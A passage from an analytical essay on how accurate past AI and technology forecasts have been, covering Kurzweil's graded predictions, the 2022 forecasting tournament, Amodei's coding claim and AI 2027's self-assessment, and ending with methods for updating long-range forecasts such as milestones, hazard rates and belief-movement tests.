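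| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No. Programs mostly proved known results | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though a person had posed the problem |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Hardly. A computer in Illinois had already composed a string quartet, but mainly as an experiment | Programs wrote convincing imitations of Bach by the 1990s. No date is clearly the right one |
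| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No, though psychologists increasingly described the mind as a processor of information | Computer models became common, but most theories still don't take this form |

None of the four predictions came true on time. The chess prediction came true 29 years late, after about four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. It is the only one that can be checked unambiguously, since the others depend on what counts as "important", "considerable" or a statement about a program.

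But anyone who concluded in 1968 that machines would never do these things made a worse mistake. The chess and theorem predictions described reasonably well what computers would eventually do, though the deadline was far too early.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Collecting every available prediction is fairer than singling out Simon and Newell, who are easy to pick because they were famous and wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. The paper reduced each of the 95 to a single median date and compared the predictions of experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed.

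"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) found no visible difference between expert predictions, non-expert predictions and past predictions that had already failed. Experts contradicted one another widely, and experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because judgement improves when people make similar predictions often and soon learn whether they were right, which nobody can do when predicting the arrival of human-level AI.

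The study measures disagreement more than accuracy, since many of the predicted dates were still in the future. The experts disagreed so widely that most of them must be wrong, but a few may have had good reasons for their dates. Earlier predictions had failed, but "20 years away" will be right at some point if human-level AI ever arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict a breakthrough just in time to benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked up when her colleagues expected people to be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to fall around each colleague's seventieth birthday.

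The 95 predictions didn't fit this pattern. Many fell well before or well after the end of the predictor's expected life. But the researchers tested a strong version of the law, in which AI arrives just before the predictor dies. A weaker version, that most people expect AI within their lifetime, is harder to test, because a 45-year-old who says "in 20 years", as many predictors do, will fit it whether or not hope influenced the prediction.

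### Grading Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made so many dated predictions that several people have graded them. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. (His best-known prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is the subject of a wager with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.)

Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions and reported that 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off, for a total of 86%. Outside assessors rated his predictions much lower. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) cites an earlier assessment that found his predictions for 2009 about evenly split between right and wrong. For 2019, volunteers graded 105 separate statements and judged more than half plainly false.

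The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest grade. He checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure, and found that 7% were accurate.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, mostly for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Outside assessors | Those for 2009 | About half right |
| Outside assessors | 105 statements about 2019 | More than half plainly false |
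| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% accurate |

The 12 late predictions explain part of the gap, since Kurzweil's own figure falls to 78% without them. The graders also used different lists of predictions and divided them differently. The division affects the score because a paragraph with three safe predictions that succeed and one bold one that fails counts as 75% right, though a reader may remember only the failure.

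The rest probably comes from how generously each grader read the evidence. Luu argues that Kurzweil habitually "rounds up" facts to fit his theory of accelerating progress. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that the annual gain would exceed a full year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Someone who rounds up when making a forecast will presumably do the same when grading one. If the forecast was that most people would use some device, a generous grader will count it as correct once the device is on sale, without checking how many people own one as a strict grader would.

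These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil had unusual foresight, because nobody asked a comparison group to make predictions in 1999. The organiser of the 2019 assessment suspects that most people's predictions from 1999 would have been "a lot worse", which may well be true.

### A kinder verdict on futurists

For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research to examine predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI. Karnofsky tried to avoid judging futurists by their most famous successes, and none of the three was famous mainly for having been right.

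Some of their predictions were impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that people would use their telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read from books. Karnofsky thought that overall the three writers did about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might do at something they tried, though he didn't claim they were reliable. He argued that their record gives no reason to dismiss long-range predictions about AI, which he thinks have better support than theirs did.

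Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict. Only three had made enough clear predictions to receive an accuracy score. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had been too vague or had predicted events too far in the future. Luu blames forecasters' habit of applying a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they know only superficially.

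Luu also looked at people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft foresaw the importance of various technologies with "uncanny accuracy", though their predictions were too vague about dates to score. Luu attributes their success to detailed knowledge of the industry. But Luu chose these people from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. People who made equally well-informed predictions and were wrong are less likely to come to mind.

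The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% on Luu's list, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. A success rate like his means little without some measure of how hard the predictions were.

According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu thinks the record counts against today's attempts to predict the distant future. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* replies that Luu judges track records by unusual standards, and notes that Karnofsky's view of Kurzweil as "fine" to "mediocre" relied on two earlier analyses. Much of the dispute is therefore about how accurate forecasts must be to count as good. Getting half of one's ten-year predictions right is impressive if hardly anyone else could have done it, but it is not accurate enough for a government that has to act on each prediction.

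### What the record supports about AI in 2035

None of these studies scored a large set of ten-year AI forecasts with probabilities attached, so they don't show how likely Altman's prediction of superintelligence is to come true. But they do give reasons to trust some kinds of forecast more than others.

A forecaster's confidence is weak evidence. Fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" innovations arrived on time, so a forecaster who calls something "almost certain" still needs to give reasons. So does an AI researcher who predicts a date for human-level AI, at least until researchers have a better record than the one Armstrong and Sotala found. Expertise did help in forecasts about nuclear weapons, but those experts knew which countries had the means and motive to build a bomb, and nobody has an equally well-tested list of what superintelligence requires.

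Forecasts based on numerical trends have the best record. The more successful reports in Mullins's sample mostly extended a measured quantity, such as the number of people living in cities, to predict the same quantity later. Kurzweil also relied on trends, but he took the rapid growth of computing power as a sign that lifespans and the economy would accelerate as well, which may explain why his forecasts did worse. By that standard, a projection of METR's task time horizon to 2030 has more support than a date for superintelligence based on the same curve, although the measurements themselves are uncertain.

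Forecasts of AI's economic effects are probably the least reliable. In Mullins's sample, economic forecasts succeeded about half as often as technological ones, and a forecast about AI and growth in 2035 has to be right about both the technology and the economy.

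## AI predictions whose dates have already passed

The dates of many shorter-term AI forecasts have already passed. These are an easier test than ten-year forecasts, because forecasters looking one to three years ahead can rely on trends that may not last until 2035. But the forecasts are at least about AI, and some of the forecasters gave probabilities.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

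From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then revised them in mixed groups. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast more accurately.

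By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
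| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65 to 1, but the results are correlated, so they are probably much closer to one independent surprise than to four.

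Google DeepMind's system also only just reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff that year. With one point fewer, it would have missed gold despite being almost as good at mathematics.

Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all these questions, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate. The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions.

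Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "Nothing changes" would still have been a very inaccurate forecast for the AI tests.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. The medians may have been more accurate than assuming nothing would change, though the evidence is weak, and they were not clearly more accurate than extending the existing trend.

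### Choosing whom to trust about 2035

The participants had also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, so the institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters gave different estimates. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and these estimates were all close to zero.

The superforecasters and the AI experts in this tournament disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of about eight. We can't settle the disagreement by siding with the most accurate participants, because their estimates were spread across the range like everyone else's.

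A good short-run record may still be a sign of accuracy on long-run questions, despite this result. Nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are right, so the tournament can't show whether the people who were accurate on short-run questions will also be accurate on long-run ones. And 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. In the Metaculus simulation described earlier, the worse of two forecasters won about a quarter of contests with 50 questions. With that much luck involved, a real but modest link between skill and long-run estimates could easily be missed.

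For forecasts about 2035, the title "superforecaster" is a weak reason to prefer one person's date for AGI over another's. A forecaster's record on AI questions is more relevant, and the experts' record on those is slightly better. The median forecast of a varied group is likely to be more accurate than any one member's, but it should still be compared with a simple trend.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The answers will show how accurately the same people forecast over eight years instead of three.

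### Five claims from executives and researchers

Few executives give probabilities, so their claims can only be checked against their wording. The table lists five well-known ones.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years" | 2021 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong on any broad reading |
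| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Arguably right, but too hedged to fail |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong, though Anthropic got there later |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of having an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |

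Hinton advised people to "stop training radiologists now" and called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would soon do better than radiologists. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this prediction as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country still has a shortage of them.

That is good evidence against the advice, but Hinton's prediction was about ability, not jobs. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, because someone also has to talk to surgeons and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The prediction was still wrong as worded, because by 2021 deep learning had matched specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding breast cancer in mammograms, but not on the full range of scans radiologists read. Hinton later said he had spoken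 too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Musk's claim gives a date and a rough probability, since "probably" means more than half, but no test for whether it came true. It still fails, because the best AI agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and even at the Mathematical Olympiad, several teenagers outscored the AI systems.

AI Forecast Ledger also marks Altman's claim as missed, which seems harsh. He wrote only that agents "may" arrive, and programmers were using them heavily by the end of 2025, though few people used them for general office work. Anyone who took Altman to mean that ordinary companies would soon have AI colleagues was misled, but his sentence doesn't commit him to that.

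When Altman announced OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern, he said the company might "totally fail" to meet it. OpenAI later judged for itself whether it had succeeded, and it never published a test for what counts as an intern. The word "intern" sets no clear standard, because a closely supervised human intern can be anything from a great help to a burden.

### Amodei and 90% of code

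On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. The deadline for the 90% prediction therefore fell between June and September 2025. The twelve-month prediction is hardly a forecast because of the "may", although people often quote it as one.

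About six months after Amodei made his coding prediction, Palazzolo and Drew declared it wrong in *Why Anthropic’s Coding Prediction Hasn’t Panned Out*. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

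Amodei didn't limit his claim to any company, and across the industry it was far off. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, puts the share of code written by AI at about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft by mid-2025. Those figures are close to an estimate that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave the day after Amodei spoke. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AI could write 20% to 30% of code, "not 90%".

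*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the prediction to be about Anthropic alone and calls this reading charitable. A commenter on the forum post *Dario Amodei* wasn't sure the reading was charitable. AI might write a larger share of the code at firms that produce a lot of routine code than at a company building something new, though Anthropic's staff also have unusually easy access to its models and more reason to use them.

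The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. The usual measure is lines *merged*, meaning added to the shared code that a company keeps and uses. By that measure, Redwood Research estimated Anthropic's overall share at about 50% in October 2025. Counting all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and deletes, would put it closer to 90%.

The share of code written by AI can also rise without AI taking over any work. Suppose a team keeps writing 100 lines a day by hand, and AI adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have made. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, and the programmers are as busy as before. Redwood Research would still count this in Amodei's favour, provided the tools are the kind of thing people might have written.

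In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It explained that the higher estimates Anthropic's leaders had given in public included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic's later prospectus for its stock market listing put Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company doesn't specify what it counts as a contribution.

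| Whose code, and what counts | 90% by September 2025? | 90% by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| All software, lines in use | No, far below | No industry-wide figure |
| Anthropic, merged lines | No, about 50% | Probably, depending on what a "contribution" is |
| Anthropic, all useful code | Possibly | Yes |
| Some Anthropic teams, merged lines | Yes | Yes |

The first row gives the ordinary reading, so trackers are right to mark the prediction as missed. Redwood Research had also asked Anthropic to define its figure exactly and publish it somewhere more formal than an interview. A prospectus is formal, since false statements in one can lead to lawsuits, but the exact definition is still missing.

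However, scoring the prediction only as missed doesn't show how it compares with rival predictions. Redwood Research suggests reading it as a 65% chance of success within six months. If a rival had given 20%, the miss would favor the rival by a likelihood ratio of 80 to 35, or 2.3 to 1, which is mild evidence. If the middle of Amodei's range was four and a half months, Anthropic took about four times as long as he expected. Someone who had predicted in March 2025 that it would take five years would have been wrong by a factor of 3.3 in the other direction, which is nearly as bad.

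Computer chess also took about four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted. For Amodei the error came to roughly a year, and for them it was 29 years. The same error applied to Altman's ten-year prediction of superintelligence would move it from 2035 to 2065. (Two cases don't make a rule, but they show why a short delay on a short forecast shouldn't reassure anyone about a long one.)

In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged the prediction wrong mainly because it was "too facile". That seems fair, because the number doesn't mean what many listeners thought. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase "almost certainly" overstates the real gain in productivity.

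### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded it

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. Its authors graded it themselves in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 100% means the world kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 65%.

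| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Agents that act as personal assistants exist but struggle to find users | Broadly right |

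The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors instead grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. This reasonable choice lowered their own score.

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the model. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast because readers in April 2025 saw only the original, faster curve.

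Outsiders have graded the scenario both more kindly and more harshly than its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027* put the real world only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, partly by using higher SWE-bench scores than the authors later accepted. The newsletter Second Thoughts gave more weight to how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives nearly everything that happens later in the scenario. The authors' score on that measure was 17%. They replied that the score was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

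The group graded itself again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) and put the pace of AI progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. It had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, and SWE-bench had been one of its worst misses, so the new estimate doesn't show that AI caught up with the scenario.

The authors judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. They found the section on mid-2026 less accurate. In that section, China's government brings the country's AI projects together and puts a huge effort into acquiring chips, but the authors saw no sign of this. The leading American company also secures its systems against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, which the authors doubted any company had done. They made their biggest numerical error in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They wondered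 whether they had picked a bad survey to measure this, since AI seemed to them a much bigger topic than a year earlier.

A pace of 65% or 80% is a good result for a detailed scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But the predictions for 2025 and early 2026 mostly test whether existing trends continued. None of them tests the most disputed part of the scenario, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence within about a year.

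Forecasters underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, but they sometimes overestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted results for the end of 2025. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual best was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, made the same two errors in that survey and noted that forecasters are usually accused of the opposite.

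### Sceptics who were wrong

People who doubt AI have also made failed predictions, though these attract less attention. In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered such questions easily a year later. Some of LeCun's supporters would say that GPT-4 answers them without understanding, in which case his example was a poor test of understanding.

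Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect betting record, bet in January 2023 that no AI would get As on five of six of his midterm exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of his exams. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March, so most of the improvement he had bet against seeing within six years took about two months.

Even forecasters who expect fast progress have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she decided that the prediction had probably already failed, although the case turned out to be more ambiguous than she first thought.

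Optimists' and sceptics' predictions tend to fail in different ways. A prediction that AI will do something by 2025 is wrong if AI hasn't done it when the year ends, even if it succeeds in 2026. A single success refutes a prediction that AI will never do something, but no date can confirm it. Counting each side's failures is therefore a poor way to judge which side understands AI better. It would be fairer to compare the probabilities each side gives for AI doing a particular thing by a particular date. Krishna and Amodei came close to this by giving different percentages for the same quantity, but Krishna gave no deadline and neither said whose code he meant.

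### What a tracker's hit rate measures

Several websites list predictions about AI and mark them right or wrong. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had 11 predictions, five of them settled. One of those five had come true, so the site reports a success rate of 20%.

According to the site, it logs the "loudest" public predictions, and these are usually bold. Suppose an executive makes ten dramatic predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, and 90 dull ones, each with an 80% chance. About 74 of the 100 will come true. A website that lists only the dramatic ones will show a success rate of about 20%, which is correct for those ten but far below the executive's overall accuracy.

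Sometimes people choose a prediction because they expect it to fail. John Gruber of Daring Fireball put a reminder in his calendar about Amodei's claim in March 2025, suspecting that it would "make for a laugh" a year later. He did choose it before knowing the result, whereas most lists include predictions that became famous because they had failed.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) labels every entry either "falsified" or "open", so it leaves out predictions that came true. Some of its entries weren't predictions. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said that "one of our goals" for Facebook, now Meta, was to beat human-level vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years, and the archive lists this as falsified. It also lists as falsified Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could "probably" automate any mental task that takes under a second "either now or in the near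 future", though the remark gives no deadline.

Leaving out uncertain forecasts also distorts the result. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) sensibly excludes vague claims, but it excludes some hedged probabilities too. The forecasters who remain tend to be those who sounded certain, so the list will make forecasters as a group look more overconfident than they are.

The one success on AI Forecast Ledger shows another problem, because it seems odd to credit someone with predicting an event he thought would probably not happen. The site says that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted Olympiad gold by 2025, in a disagreement with Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance above 16%, while Christiano put it at 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1.

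Lists with many deadlines are biased in the opposite direction. A prediction that AI will do something by 2030 can come true in 2026, but it can't fail until 2030. Early counts will therefore include too many successes, unless the website waits for each prediction's deadline before counting it.

The State of AI Report avoids most of these problems by grading every forecast it has published. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. However, its authors chose what to forecast and gave no probabilities, so it is hard to judge how good 48% is.

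*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected AGI by about 2027. It judges three to be on track, one wrong (that freely available models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers who suspect the grader of being too generous can check that evidence later themselves.

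## Testing a 2035 forecast before 2035

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 for another nine years, but some of its implications should be visible sooner. If superintelligence is coming by 2035, AI should probably pass lesser milestones by 2028 and 2031. If several years pass without such progress, the probability of superintelligence by 2035 should fall. How forecasters revise their probabilities, and whether those probabilities are consistent with each other, is also evidence of how carefully they are thinking.

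### Milestones for 2028 and 2031

An earlier example defined superintelligence as AI that beats leading specialists in at least 18 of 20 fields. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and names two milestones. The first is that AI wins in at least 10 fields by the end of 2028, which the forecaster thinks is 60% likely. The second is that it wins in at least 15 by the end of 2031. The forecaster also says in advance what the 2035 probability will become after each possible result.

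| Result | Chance of this result | New probability for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes both milestones | 45% | 88% |
| Passes 2028, misses 2031 | 15% | 16% |
| Misses 2028, passes 2031 | 10% | 62% |
| Misses both | 30% | 6% |

Multiplying each chance by the new probability and adding up the rows gives 50%, the original forecast. Any consistent forecaster's numbers must average out to the original forecast in this way. Someone who says that passing the 2028 milestone would raise the forecast from 50% to 70% therefore can't also say that missing it would change nothing. Passing has a 60% chance, so missing must lower the forecast to 20%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

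Critics of a prediction can name milestones too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. The author still expects impressive AI by early 2027, which might make research engineering inside the leading companies about twice as fast and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full day. But outsiders may have to wait to find out if companies don't release their best systems quickly, and it is unclear what probability Anthropic gave its prediction.

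Sarma and colleagues want governments to set similar triggers for rethinking their plans. Their two examples are AI independently completing software projects of several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against forecasts of slow progress. A government that used only these triggers would never have a reason to move its expected dates later, so it also needs triggers for when AI progresses more slowly than expected.

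### Ranking milestones by what they would reveal

The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* help find good milestones. Interviewers asked each expert to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then to name earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. They usually asked about three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, the expert gave a new estimate of the chance of extinction assuming it happened, which linked the earlier events to the distant one like branches of a tree.

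McCaslin and colleagues then ranked the resulting questions by their *value of information*. If U is the final outcome and c is the earlier event, this is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far the forecast moves from q to p. The result is the average improvement a forecaster expects in the logarithmic score from learning whether c happened. The researchers divide it by the improvement from learning the final outcome itself, which is the most that any question can be worth.

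In the example above, the forecaster expects a logarithmic score of 0.693 before 2028 and 0.567 after learning the 2028 result. The milestone is therefore worth 18% of the maximum. A milestone with a 1% chance of happening would be worth about 1%, even if reaching it made superintelligence certain, because the forecaster would almost never learn much from it.

Real questions scored much lower than 18%. Eight superforecasters rated a selection, and the highest score was 6.3%, for a question on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. A question about AI systems shutting many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030 came second, at 3.6%. The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test, one of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms, scored 0.27%. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the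 interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones.

That comparison somewhat favors the interview questions. The same eight people had already rated all 75 of them, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers kept mostly the questions rated highly by those eight or by colleagues standing in for the experts. The popular questions were not filtered this way. The rankings are also fragile, because one enthusiastic rater could move a question close to the top, and for every question at least one person expected to learn little or nothing.

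A bigger uncertainty is whether people will change their minds as much as they say they will. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus has already published four of the most informative questions as conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if the earlier event happens and if it doesn't.

### What it means if nothing happens

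A forecast should also change when there is no news. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and thinks the hazard rate is the same every year. That rate is 6.7% a year, because (1 − 0.067)^10 = 0.5. If superintelligence still doesn't exist at the end of 2030, five years remain, and the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.067)^5, or 29%, even if AI has progressed as fast as people expected.

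If the hazard changes over time, so does the result. With F(t) for the chance that the forecaster originally gave to the event happening by date t, the chance by 2035 if nothing has happened by t is

(F(2035) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The table applies this to four hazards that all give 50% at the start.

| Hazard from 2026 to 2035 | Original chance by end of 2030 | 2035 forecast if nothing by end of 2028 | If nothing by end of 2030 | If nothing by end of 2033 |
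|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29% | 38% | 29% | 13% |
| Rises steadily from zero | 16% | 47% | 41% | 22% |
| Zero until the end of 2030, then constant | 0% | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Falls steadily to zero | 41% | 29% | 16% | 3% |

All four are defensible. The hazard might rise if AI speeds up AI research, or fall if today's methods will either succeed soon or run out of data and chips. But a forecaster who hasn't chosen one can wait until 2030 and then pick whichever makes five years without superintelligence look unimportant. A forecaster who chooses in advance can be proved wrong. For example, someone who says the hazard is zero until the end of 2030 loses nothing if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, but is wrong if it arrives in 2029.

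The same calculation applies to Altman's "almost certain". If he meant 95% by December 2035, a constant hazard implies a 78% chance by the end of 2030, and a steadily rising one implies 53%. If the predicted event hasn't happened by then, his forecast should fall to 78% in the first case and 89% in the second. He would still be confident that it will happen by 2035, even though his original forecast implied that it was more likely than not to happen by the end of 2030.

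When forecasters give several dates, we can roughly work out their hazard, the yearly chance that the event happens if it hasn't already. The LEAP experts' median dates for AGI, combined with their 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, imply a probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The hazard is then about 1.6% a year until 2039 and 2.6% afterwards. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, their probability for 2050 should fall from 40% to 25%.

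The forecast falls faster when the forecaster is unsure of the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 1% a year. The chance of the event within ten years is then 49%. After five years without the event, the chance that it happens in the remaining five is only 21%, both because less time is left and because the lower hazard now seems more likely.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

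A forecaster who expects to say 60% next year should say 60% now. The next change may be up or down, but it should average zero. With the constant hazard above, the forecast will probably fall from 50% to 46% in the first year. It is still unbiased, because the 93% chance of a small fall balances the 7% chance of a jump to 100%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this principle into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news, and if they become certain with hardly any movement, they are probably ignoring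 it.

The proof is short. When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

If p′ is equal to p on average, the right-hand side is zero on average.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2035 probabilities of 50%, 60%, 45% and 65% in four successive years. The changes are 10, 15 and 20 percentage points, so movement is 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0725. Uncertainty has fallen by 0.0225, from 0.25 to 0.2275. The forecaster has moved about three times as much as that reduction would justify.

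A single series can easily look this bad by luck. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance that both are heads. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to zero. Movement is 0.31 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.19, although each forecast was correct given the tosses so far. The two are equal only on average over the four possible pairs of tosses.

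One series of forecasts that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known can show with 95% confidence that the forecaster didn't update rationally only if its movement, the sum of the squared revisions, exceeds 2.07. Augenblick and Rabin suspect from simulations that about 1.31 would be enough. At that lower threshold, nine annual revisions of equal size would still have to be about 38 percentage points each. No single series, however flat, can show that someone moved too little.

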